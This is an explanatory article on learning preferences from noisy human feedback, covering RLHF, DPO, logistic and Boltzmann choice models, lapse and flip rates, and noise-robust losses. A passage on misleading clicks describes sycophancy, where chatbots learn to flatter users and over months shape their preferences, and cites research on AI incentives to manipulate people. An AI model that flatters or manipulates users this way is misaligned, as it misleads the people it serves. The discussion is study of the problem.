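# Learning preferences from noisy human feedback

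## How a choice becomes evidence about a preference

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a system estimates people's preferences from their behaviour, such as which of two answers they pick, what score they give, and what they correct, copy or ignore. Chatbot developers rely on it because nobody knows how to write "be helpful" as a formula, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. However, people sometimes click the wrong button, favour whatever sounds confident, disagree with each other or change their minds, so a system that treats every choice as accurate learns the mistakes along with the preferences. Separating the two requires an assumption about how people err, and much of the research concerns what that assumption should be.

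### Reward functions, comparisons and RLHF

The learner tries to recover a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or response a number for how much a person prefers it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error at earning reward, an engineer writes that rule by hand. This works for a game with a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it does not work because the rule would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often reward behaviour nobody wanted.

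They instead estimated the reward function from comparisons, which are judgements that one of two options is better. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and marked one clip as better, marked the two as equal, or said that they could not compare them. A neural network fitted to these answers then supplied the reward that the program trained on. A model trained to estimate the reward function from human feedback in this way is called a reward model. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers had no hand-written reward.

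Training a system to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The version that became standard for language models comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described three steps:

1. Some 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts).
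2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairwise comparisons, 36 of them for nine answers, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these (33,000 prompts).
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly (31,000 prompts), with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

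The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting system, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when the InstructGPT model was a hundred times smaller. In step 3, the reward model replaces the contractors' judgments, so its errors about their preferences become part of the training target. The penalty partly protects against this, because the reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those people judged.

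Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that step 3 has an exact solution in theory. Given any reward function and the drift penalty, a formula gives the probability that the ideal model should assign to each answer. The formula can be rearranged to calculate a reward from the language model itself. An answer's implied reward rises with the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the largest adjustments where the implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it makes the same assumption about how people choose and has the same problems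 when that assumption is false.

### The logistic choice rule

That assumption is the logistic choice rule, also called the Bradley–Terry model. If rA and rB are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two answers have equal rewards, the chance that a person chooses answer A is 50%. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and more than 99% if it is higher by 5. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

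The logistic rule assumes that people err in a particular way. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the usual derivation. Each answer has a fixed value to the person, a random disturbance shifts that value at the moment of choosing, and the person picks whichever total is higher. If the disturbances are independent and have a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the logistic rule follows exactly. People therefore err often when two answers are close in value and rarely when they are far apart. Many researchers also multiply the reward difference by a rationality coefficient, β, which sets how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. In the formula above, β is 1.

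The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer leaves all the predicted choices the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model's score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. In a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that, in practice, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

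Bayes' rule lets us go from the probability of a choice given the rewards to the probability of the rewards given the choice. Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely at the start, that answer A is better by 1 or that answer B is better by 1. A person then picks A. Under the logistic rule, the probability of that choice is 0.73 if A is better and 0.27 if B is better. Multiplying each by the starting probability of one half, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives a 73% probability that A is better.

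Suppose the person picks A three times out of three. The probability of that run is 0.73 cubed, or 0.39, if A is better and 0.27 cubed, or 0.02, if B is better, so the probability that A is better rises to 95%. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by about 2.7, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. Two choices of A and one of B therefore leave the probability at 73%, the same as after a single choice of A.

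The strength of this evidence depends entirely on the ratio of 0.73 to 0.27, which comes from the choice rule, not from observation. If a person clicks at random, both numbers are 0.5, and even a thousand choices of A would not change the relative probability of the two hypotheses. Extending the calculation from one choice to three also requires the errors to be independent. If someone misread the same sentence all three times, their choices provide at most one piece of evidence.

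Real reward learning has far more than two hypotheses, and the full Bayesian calculation is usually infeasible, so developers follow the same logic but search only for the single reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable.

### Kinds of feedback

Comparisons are the simplest case, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a learner can treat many other kinds of behaviour as choices too. It needs to know which options the person was choosing among, and what each option would mean for the system's own behaviour, so that the reward function has something to score. The main kinds are:

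- Comparisons. A user sees two chatbot answers and picks one.
- Ratings. An annotator, meaning a person recruited to judge a system's outputs, gives an answer four points out of five.
- Demonstrations. A contractor writes the answer that the chatbot should have given. The options are all the answers the contractor might have written.
- Corrections. Someone pushes a robot's arm onto a different path. The options are all the pushes the person might have made.
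- Behaviour traces. A user copies an answer into a document, or reads it and leaves.

Jeon and colleagues worked through the case of an off switch. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person valued stopping it more than whatever it was about to do. This inference depends on knowing which options the person had, and the learner has to guess them unless the feedback is a comparison. For example, a contractor's demonstration may be mediocre because the contractor could not write a better one. People also do not always demonstrate what they would want from a machine. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason to ask people to judge behaviour instead.

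Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person means to give, such as a comparison, a rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that is read as a judgement but not meant as one, such as a click, a copy, an edit or leaving. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, based on whether the person gives the feedback consciously. Demonstrations and corrections are usually explicit, because people offer them in order to teach. But the same act can be either kind of feedback. Fixing a draft email is explicit feedback when an annotator does it on request, but implicit when a user does it in order to send the email.

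Implicit feedback is easy to collect, since products already record it in their interaction logs, and it can be informative. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid participants as they read chatbot answers. Adding these traces raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. But a user's inaction is hard to interpret. In the model of Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in a situation where people copy things. People copy facts into documents but seldom copy small talk, even if they enjoyed it. An answer that nobody copied may therefore have been bad, or it may have been a good answer that users had no reason to copy.

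### Five ways a recorded choice can mislead

Explicit choices can also mislead a learner. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of a plan to open a café, and the chatbot shows two answers. Answer A is four sentences long and points out that the plan underestimates the rent. Answer B is a page long, calls the plan promising and never mentions the rent. The user clicks B. A learner that applies the logistic rule will raise its estimate of B's reward relative to A's, and will also raise its estimate for long, encouraging answers in general. That could be a mistake for at least five reasons.

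The click may be a random error, made because the user hit the wrong button or skimmed both answers. Such errors favor each answer about equally, so with enough users they slow learning but don't change the ranking. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that 10% of responses were random. Their frequency is hard to measure. Ouyang's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but the disagreements include both errors and real differences of opinion.

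The choice may instead reflect a systematic error, one that leans in one direction and so does not average out with more data. Here the user reads both answers, wants the plan assessed, and picks B anyway because a full page looks like careful work and praise is pleasant. If other users lean the same way, a million such clicks would only make the learner more certain of the wrong conclusion. In the experiments of *PRISM-X* (2026), people were more likely to rank an answer best the more sycophantic it was, that is, the more it pleased the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. That finding alone does not prove error, since some people may like flattery. The medical evidence in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) is stronger evidence of error because it compares preferences with separate scores for clinical safety. The winning answers were systematically longer and tended to do worse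 on the safety-critical scores.

Labels can also conflict without anyone making an error, because people want different things. This user has already checked the figures with an accountant and wants encouragement, while another user with the same plan wants criticism and clicks A. A learner that fits one reward function to both will treat the less common view as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two large datasets and found that annotators had diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples of these pairs that they checked by hand, differences over the right length were about twice as common as errors in the answers. Yet the reward models they tested favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where annotators diverged as on pairs where they agreed.

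Disagreement between voters can even make it impossible to find rewards that fit their pooled votes. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the pooled votes favour the first of three answers over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each by two to one. This may happen even when every voter ranks the answers consistently. Giving each answer a single reward can't reproduce these totals, because the first answer would need a higher reward than itself.

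A user may also have no settled preference, clicking only because the page requires it, and might choose differently tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They distinguish this from a preference that a person forms on the spot. For example, another annotator scored the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The second annotator's scores are some evidence of what that person weighs in judging a reply, but the first annotator's are no evidence of values, and cleaning the data cannot recover a preference that never existed. Metz and colleagues acknowledge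 in a footnote that in many settings a true reward function might not exist.

Finally, the click may be deliberate, stable and accurate, yet reflect a preference that the system helped to create. Suppose the chatbot has praised this user's ideas for six months because earlier clicks rewarded praise. By now the user expects praise and finds criticism rude, and the choice of B accurately reflects that preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems trained and deployed with people will change those people's preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. The system doesn't need a plan to do this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines a system as having an incentive to influence people whenever doing so increases the reward it receives in training. A system whose reward depends on human reactions will often meet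 that condition if people are easy to influence.

### The same clicks under different assumptions

A learner's conclusions depend on which of these explanations it allows for. Suppose 100 users with similar café plans see the two answers, and 73 choose B. The logistic rule then gives quite different results depending on where we assume the errors lie.

| Assumption about the 100 users | What 73 clicks on B imply |
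|---|---|
| All share one reward function and follow the logistic rule | B is better by 1.0 |
| One in five clicks without reading; the rest follow the rule | B is better by 1.3 |
| Half have no preference and click at random; the rest follow the rule | B is better by 3.2 for those who have a preference |
| Length and praise add 1.5 to B's pull without making it any more what users want | A is better by 0.5 |
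| Users want different things and never err | 73 users prefer B and 27 prefer A |

All five rows fit the 73 clicks perfectly. More data of the same kind would not help, since 730,000 clicks out of a million would fit them equally well. To choose between the rows, a learner needs something else, such as the same person's answers to a repeated question, a set of answers that experts have checked, or outside knowledge of what sways people. A developer who fits a standard reward model without thinking about error has in effect chosen the first row.

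Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer statistical models exist, with a term for each annotator, each item and each known bias, but doubt that they are enough to settle the matter. The second and third rows show why. In both, some share of users click at random, and the formulas differ only in the size of that share. But the users in the second row, who did not read the answers, presumably have a preference that the learner might reasonably guess from the other users, while the users in the third row have none.

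## Errors that grow as the options get closer

Developers who fit a standard reward model usually treat everyone as equally careful. They fix the rationality coefficient β at 1. The Boltzmann model, named after a formula in physics, allows other values of β and any number of options:

P(choosing option c) = exp(β × reward of c) / (the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

When β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person picks the best option more and more reliably, and a negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worst. With two options, the formula reduces to the logistic choice rule with the reward difference multiplied by β. The chance of picking the worse of two options is then:

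| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |

This steep fall is plausible for errors of judgement but less so for accidental clicks, which are about equally likely whatever the gap between the options.

### Deriving the formula from a shortfall

The usual derivation assumes random disturbances with a Gumbel distribution. Jeon and colleagues instead assume that a person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount. They borrow the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough.

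Many patterns of choice produce the same average shortfall. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a person accepts an average shortfall of 0.5. That person might split their choices evenly between the best and middle answers, or pick the best three times in four and the worst otherwise. Jeon and colleagues choose among such patterns using the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the principle is to choose the most spread-out set that fits the known facts, because any other set would assume information that nobody has.

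Calculus then shows that maximising entropy while holding the average reward fixed requires the logarithm of each option's probability to equal β times its reward, plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann formula. In the example, the probabilities are about 62%, 27% and 12%, so each step down in reward divides the probability by 2.3, and β is 0.83. Every shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. A shortfall close to 0 gives a very large β, and a shortfall of 1, which random clicking would produce here, gives a β of 0.

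This makes the Boltzmann model a sensible guess when all we know about a person's errors is the average shortfall, but it isn't evidence that people actually err this way. A modeller who knows more, such as that two options are nearly identical or that the person made the same mistake yesterday, has reason to use different probabilities.

β also has a more psychological interpretation. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a result of Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun about a person who starts out indifferent and can spend only limited effort finding out which options are good. The person's best strategy is to choose according to the Boltzmann formula, with β set by the effort they spend. If that is right, β depends on the task as well as the person. The same annotator could have a high β when comparing two short jokes and a low one when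 comparing two long answers about tax law.

### What else the person could have chosen

The formula sums over all the options, so the strength of the evidence depends on what the person turned down. In a comparison this is one alternative, but in a demonstration it is every other possible path. The options in a correction are pushes on the robot's arm, which have no reward of their own. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a "grounding function", a rule that translates each push into robot behaviour. The rule bends the robot's planned path smoothly through the position the arm was pushed to, keeping the path's start and end in place, and the learner treats the push as a choice of that bent path over all the others.

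A larger set of options can make a choice more informative. Suppose a learner is weighing two hypotheses: either one path is better than every alternative by 1, or all the paths are equally good. With β at 1, a person choosing between that path and a single alternative picks it with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the choice multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5. If the person chooses from a hundred paths instead, the probabilities are 0.027 and 0.010, and the same choice multiplies the odds by 2.7.

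Some kinds of feedback are harder to model as choices. People tend to praise or punish a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. Ratings are harder still. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, and in its version of a rating, every possible score refers to the same behaviour. The reward of that behaviour can't by itself explain why someone gave it a four rather than a two, so the learner also has to assume something about how people use the scale.

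### Careless people and weak preferences

In the table above, someone with a β of 2 and a reward gap of 0.5 makes mistakes 27% of the time, and so does someone with a β of 1 and a gap of 1. The formula contains β and the rewards only as a product, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the predicted choices the same. Collecting more comparisons therefore can't distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones.

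Comparisons reveal the relative sizes of the gaps if β stays the same. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, the second gap is twice the first whatever β is. This is enough to rank answers for one person, and fixing β at 1 doesn't affect the ranking.

Fixing β at 1 for everyone can do harm when a learner combines preferences across people. Suppose one user picks A over B 73% of the time and another picks B over A 88% of the time. The learner infers that the second user's preference is twice as strong and lets it outweigh the first's, though the second user may just have read the answers more carefully. The scale of the rewards also matters in RLHF, where the system trades reward against a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so developers have to tune one to suit the other.

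### Measuring the strength of a preference

A learner needs evidence other than the choices to separate β from the rewards, and one candidate is how long a person takes to choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) both build on the psychological finding that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Both papers use drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option until the difference reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, and a more careful person sets a higher threshold.

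In the simplest model of this kind, the chance of an error depends on the strength of the preference multiplied by the height of the threshold, so error rates alone can't separate the two. Response times can help. If one person has a preference half as strong as another's and a threshold twice as high, they make equally many errors, but the first person takes four times as long on average. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adding response times to choices gave clearly better results on image-preference benchmarks than using choices alone. But images are quick to look at. When someone compares two long chatbot answers, much of the time goes on reading, and a slow response may only mean that the person was interrupted.

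*ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of preference strength. It still recovers rewards only up to an added constant, and only for answers connected by a chain of similar comparisons. Using response times mainly reduces the amount of data needed.

Another approach is to ask people about answers one at a time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, model each answer as having an average reward and a spread, because some answers divide people more than others. The chance that people prefer one answer to another then depends on the difference between the averages divided by the combined spread. A split vote may therefore come from a large gap between two divisive answers, whereas a standard reward model can represent it only as a small gap. But Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons can't determine the scale here either,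 since multiplying every average and every spread by the same number changes none of the predictions.

They resolve this with two "anchors", which are fixed thresholds of quality. The learner also gets labels for whether each answer clears the lower threshold and the higher one, much like sorting answers into bad, normal and good. How often an answer clears each threshold gives two equations for the two unknowns, its average reward and its spread. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer clears the lower one 69% of the time and the higher one 31% of the time, its average reward is 0.5 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 98% and 2%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is only about 0.25.

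Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets whose annotators often disagreed. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, a standard model trained on one of these datasets was right 72% of the time. Adding spreads without anchors raised this only to 73%, while versions with anchors scored 78% to 82%. The gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, where the standard model trained on the same data scored 59% and one anchored version scored 58%.

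Fang and colleagues generated the anchor labels in these experiments by applying two thresholds to scores from an existing reward model, or from a language model acting as judge, rather than collecting labels from people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about answer quality in those scores, and the estimated spreads may be a poor measure of how much people disagree. Human labels would create a different problem, because annotators may have different thresholds. If one calls nearly every answer good and another is hard to please, it is again unclear whether they differ in their preferences or in how they answer.

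### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Demonstrating a good path with an awkward joystick is harder than picking the better of two videos, so the same person probably has a different β for each. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured β by giving people a reward function to pretend was their own. Because the rewards are known, the scale problem disappears, and a learner can find the β that makes the person's feedback most probable. It can then use that β to interpret feedback about unknown rewards.

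In simulations on small maps of coloured squares, 20 pieces of feedback were enough to calibrate β. The fitted value worked about as well as the true one, and far better than the default of 1 when the simulated person was very error-prone. Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. If a person picks an option that is worse by 1 according to their real preferences, a learner that assumes a β of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the opposite preference by 2.7. A learner that assumes a β of 5 multiplies them by 148, so one mistake can outweigh a lot of correct feedback. A learner that assumes too low a β stays uncertain for longer but can still reach the right answer.

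β also affects which question is worth asking. Jeon and colleagues had found that a robot should ask for demonstrations first and then for comparisons to settle the details. Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on how error-prone the person is. Someone with a low β who can demonstrate anything will often produce a path that reveals little about the reward. With a comparison, the learner chooses both options and can make sure that either answer would be informative. At low values of β, comparisons were therefore more informative than demonstrations, even when β was the same for both.

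Ghosal and colleagues found similar results in a study with seven people. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult, with controls that slipped, and kept the comparisons easy. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

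The method relies on people pursuing an assigned goal as carefully as they pursue their own, which is easier to arrange with a map of coloured squares than with the question of what makes good advice. Fitting β also only partly corrects for consistent biases. It helped when the simulated person was short-sighted, but not when they were over-optimistic about what would happen. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β by item to counter cognitive biases, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) varies it by annotator.

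### Near-copies of the same option

The Boltzmann model makes some wrong predictions however well a learner sets β. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of a system that guesses a person's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" have equal rewards, and the model correctly predicts that each will get half the choices. If the system adds "feline" as a third option with the same reward, the model predicts a third for each. But a second word for cats would not make anyone who prefers dogs choose cats, so "dog" would still get half the choices, and "cat" and "feline" would get a quarter each.

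The mistake comes from assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available. The Boltzmann formula always satisfies IIA because adding an option changes only the denominator, which is the same for all the existing options.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on people choosing routes around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. A separate group of 37 saw the same left-hand route and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. The paper proposed dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are. This predicted 47.5%, which is closer to the observed 41%. However, it implies that the extra routes on the right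 make no difference, and they may have made a small one.

The same flaw can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, and each screen shows one short answer and three similar detailed ones. Each detailed answer gets about 23% of the choices, so the short answer wins with 30%. A learner that applies the Boltzmann model then rates short answers higher. Xu and colleagues produced this failure with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from the more informative GPT-4. The reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher even though a large majority preferred GPT-4's. Splitting longer rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, avoids this particular failure, because each comparison between a short answer and a detailed one then splits 70–30.

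Comparing answers in pairs doesn't entirely remove the problem when people disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that near-copies can change the rewards that standard RLHF learns from pairwise data. If the data cover every pair equally, a standard reward model ranks answers by the average share of votes they win against the others. In the earlier example, the pooled votes on three answers run in a circle, with each answer beating the next by two to one. All three average 50% and get the same reward. Adding a near-copy of the third answer gives the first answer another opponent that beats it, so its average falls to 44%. The second answer beats the near-copy, so its average rises to 56%. The reward model now scores the second answer above the first, although voters still prefer the first to the second by two to one.

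Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. In a test that used answers to one prompt and language models as annotators, this weighting made near-copies shift the resulting rewards much less. Their correction and the one for routes both require someone to decide in advance what counts as similar. Two answers that differ by one word may be near-copies, but they can also have opposite meanings if that word is "not".

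### The same mistake every day

The Boltzmann model also assumes that each error is independent of the others. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Most people would predict route A on the fifth day, but if the person's only goal is already known to be a short walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence, because it treats the first four choices as unrelated errors.

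Counting repeated trips as separate choices is a more serious mistake when the learner has to infer what the person wants. Suppose the person values either A more than B by 1 or B more than A by 1. With β at 1, four trips by A, counted as separate choices, put the odds that the person prefers A at 55 to 1. But the person may have chosen a route once and followed it ever since. A year of commuting would then lead to near certainty about the person's preference, based on a single decision.

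Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the exponential formula to policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. The probability that a person has a given policy is proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected total reward). Good habits are more likely than bad ones, but the model assumes that a person with a bad habit keeps it. Each observed action makes the policies that would have produced it more likely, so after a person takes route A a few times, the model predicts that they will take it again.

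The test used recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other players, even though it learned about each player only from the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes.

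Mistakes can also repeat because a person never considers the better option. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone who crosses a city by taxi when borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster. People often choose among a few familiar routines, and borrowing the bicycle wasn't one of this person's, so a learner shouldn't infer that the person likes riding in taxis. Their model keeps the Boltzmann formula but adds practised routines to the options, alongside single steps. This made it considerably better at predicting players' goals in a game of navigating between Wikipedia pages.

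The *Overcooked* results concern predicting actions when the reward is already known. Laidlaw and Dragan expect a better model of behaviour to lead to better estimates of reward, but they left that for future work. Estimating reward is difficult because four trips by route A could reflect a habit or a preference for the route, perhaps because it passes a park. A model that includes habits has to allow for both explanations.

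## Errors at a fixed rate: lapses and flipped labels

Under the Boltzmann model, people almost never pick an option that is much worse than the alternative. But annotators also press the wrong key, forget which answer was on the left, or click through the last comparisons of a long shift without reading them. These slips spoil easy comparisons as often as hard ones. The usual way to allow for them is a lapse rate, λ, which is the share of answers that a person gives at random, whatever the options are. With β at 1, the chance of a wrong answer is then

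P(wrong) = (1 − λ) × 1 / (1 + exp(reward gap)) + λ / 2

The last term is λ/2 because half of all random answers happen to be right.

| Reward gap | Wrong answers, no lapses | Wrong answers, 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% |

When the gap is small, lapses add little to an error rate that is already high. At a gap of 5, lapses account for nearly all the errors, and the error rate never falls below 5%, however large the gap.

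In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which is a lapse rate of this kind. They reasoned that a rater's chance of slipping is constant, even when the difference between two clips is extreme.

Assuming a lapse rate matters most when someone gets an easy comparison wrong. Training adjusts the rewards in small steps, and each recorded choice pulls on the gap between the two answers' rewards with a strength that depends on how improbable the choice was. Suppose the model puts answer A ahead by 5 and an annotator picks B. With no assumed lapses, that choice pulls the gap down with a strength of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. With an assumed lapse rate of 10%, the strength is only 0.11. At a gap of 1, it falls only from 0.73 to 0.61, so the model still learns from close calls.

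Too high a lapse rate limits how strong a preference the model can predict. At 10%, the model can't give any answer more than a 95% chance of winning. If careful annotators prefer A in 99 cases out of 100, no finite gap fits, so training keeps increasing the gap until something else stops it.

Much of the later research instead uses a flip rate, ε, which is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the person's true preference. In most of these models, the person first chooses by the logistic rule, and the record of that choice then flips with probability ε. A lapse rate of 10% and a flip rate of 5% give the same predictions, since half of all random answers match what the person would have picked. The flip rate also covers errors made after the choice, such as two swapped columns in a spreadsheet.

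### What wrong labels do to training

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared the effects of different errors by using programs in place of human teachers. The programs knew the true reward for each of four tasks: two in which a simulated robot learned to walk, and two in which a robot arm pressed a button or swept an object into place. One teacher was perfect. Each of the others had one peculiarity:

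- The noisy teacher followed the logistic rule with β at 1.
- The mistaken teacher identified the better clip, then gave the opposite answer 10% of the time.
- The short-sighted teacher gave each moment of a clip 10% less weight than the moment after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last 10 carried about two-thirds of the weight.
- The skipping teacher declined to answer when both clips were poor.
- The tie-marking teacher called two clips equal when their rewards were close.

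Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, one of them an updated version of the 2017 method. Both learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and tie-marking teachers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. They do not discuss the short-sighted teacher separately in their discussion of the results.

On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skipping and tie-marking teachers were more useful than the perfect one. Marking ties probably helped because a perfect teacher names a winner even when two clips are practically equal, and the label doesn't show how narrow the win was.

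Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong labels. When A is labeled the winner, it assigns a 95% chance that A won and a 5% chance that B did, rather than treating A's win as certain. This barely helped with the mistaken teacher.

Reward models for language seem less fragile. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public comparison datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy holds up until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. However, a model that keeps only 79% can be close to guessing, which scores 50%. If its best accuracy were 70%, for example, it would score about 55%.

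A reward model can remain accurate because random flips shrink a majority without reversing it. If 95% of people prefer A to B and 30% of the labels flip, A still wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model fitted to those labels ranks A first but makes the gap between A and B too small. Shen and colleagues saw this effect when they flipped more labels and the models' predictions moved towards 50%.

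Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion. With 30% of labels flipped, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.37 and a true gap of 3 becomes 0.76, so the larger gap is only about twice the smaller one instead of three times. No single adjustment to the drift penalty in RLHF restores both gaps, so developers can't correct for the shrinkage that way.

### A loss that is right on average

A developer who knows the flip rate can undo this shrinkage. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does so by changing the loss, the penalty that training is designed to minimise. The ordinary loss for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. A flipped label distorts this loss by penalising the model for giving the correct choice a high probability.

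The aim is a corrected loss, C, that equals the ordinary loss on the true label once we average over possible flips. The true label appears in the data with probability 1 − ε, and its reverse with probability ε. This has to work whichever answer the person really chose, which gives two equations:

(1 − ε) × C(true) + ε × C(false) = L(true)

(1 − ε) × C(false) + ε × C(true) = L(false)

Here L is the ordinary loss. Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes C(false). The left side becomes C(true) × ((1 − ε)² − ε²), which simplifies to C(true) × (1 − 2ε). The corrected loss for any recorded label is therefore

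C = ((1 − ε) × L(observed) − ε × L(reversed)) / (1 − 2ε)

Chowdhury and colleagues derived the same formula differently, by requiring the odds of each choice to be the same with and without flips. The formula applies to every label as recorded, so it can be used without identifying which labels are wrong.

Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the model correctly puts the better answer ahead by a margin of 1:

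| Label | Share of labels | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.313 | −0.02 |
| Flipped | 20% | 1.313 | 1.65 |
| Average | | 0.513 | 0.313 |

On average, the corrected loss exactly equals the loss on clean data. But the correction increases the loss on each flipped label. It adds a constant, ε / (1 − 2ε), to the weight on every label's gradient, including those of flipped labels. Training still moves in the right direction on average because correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

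An earlier method, Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023), applies label smoothing to DPO and subtracts ε from the force instead. This makes training more cautious but doesn't recover the clean loss.

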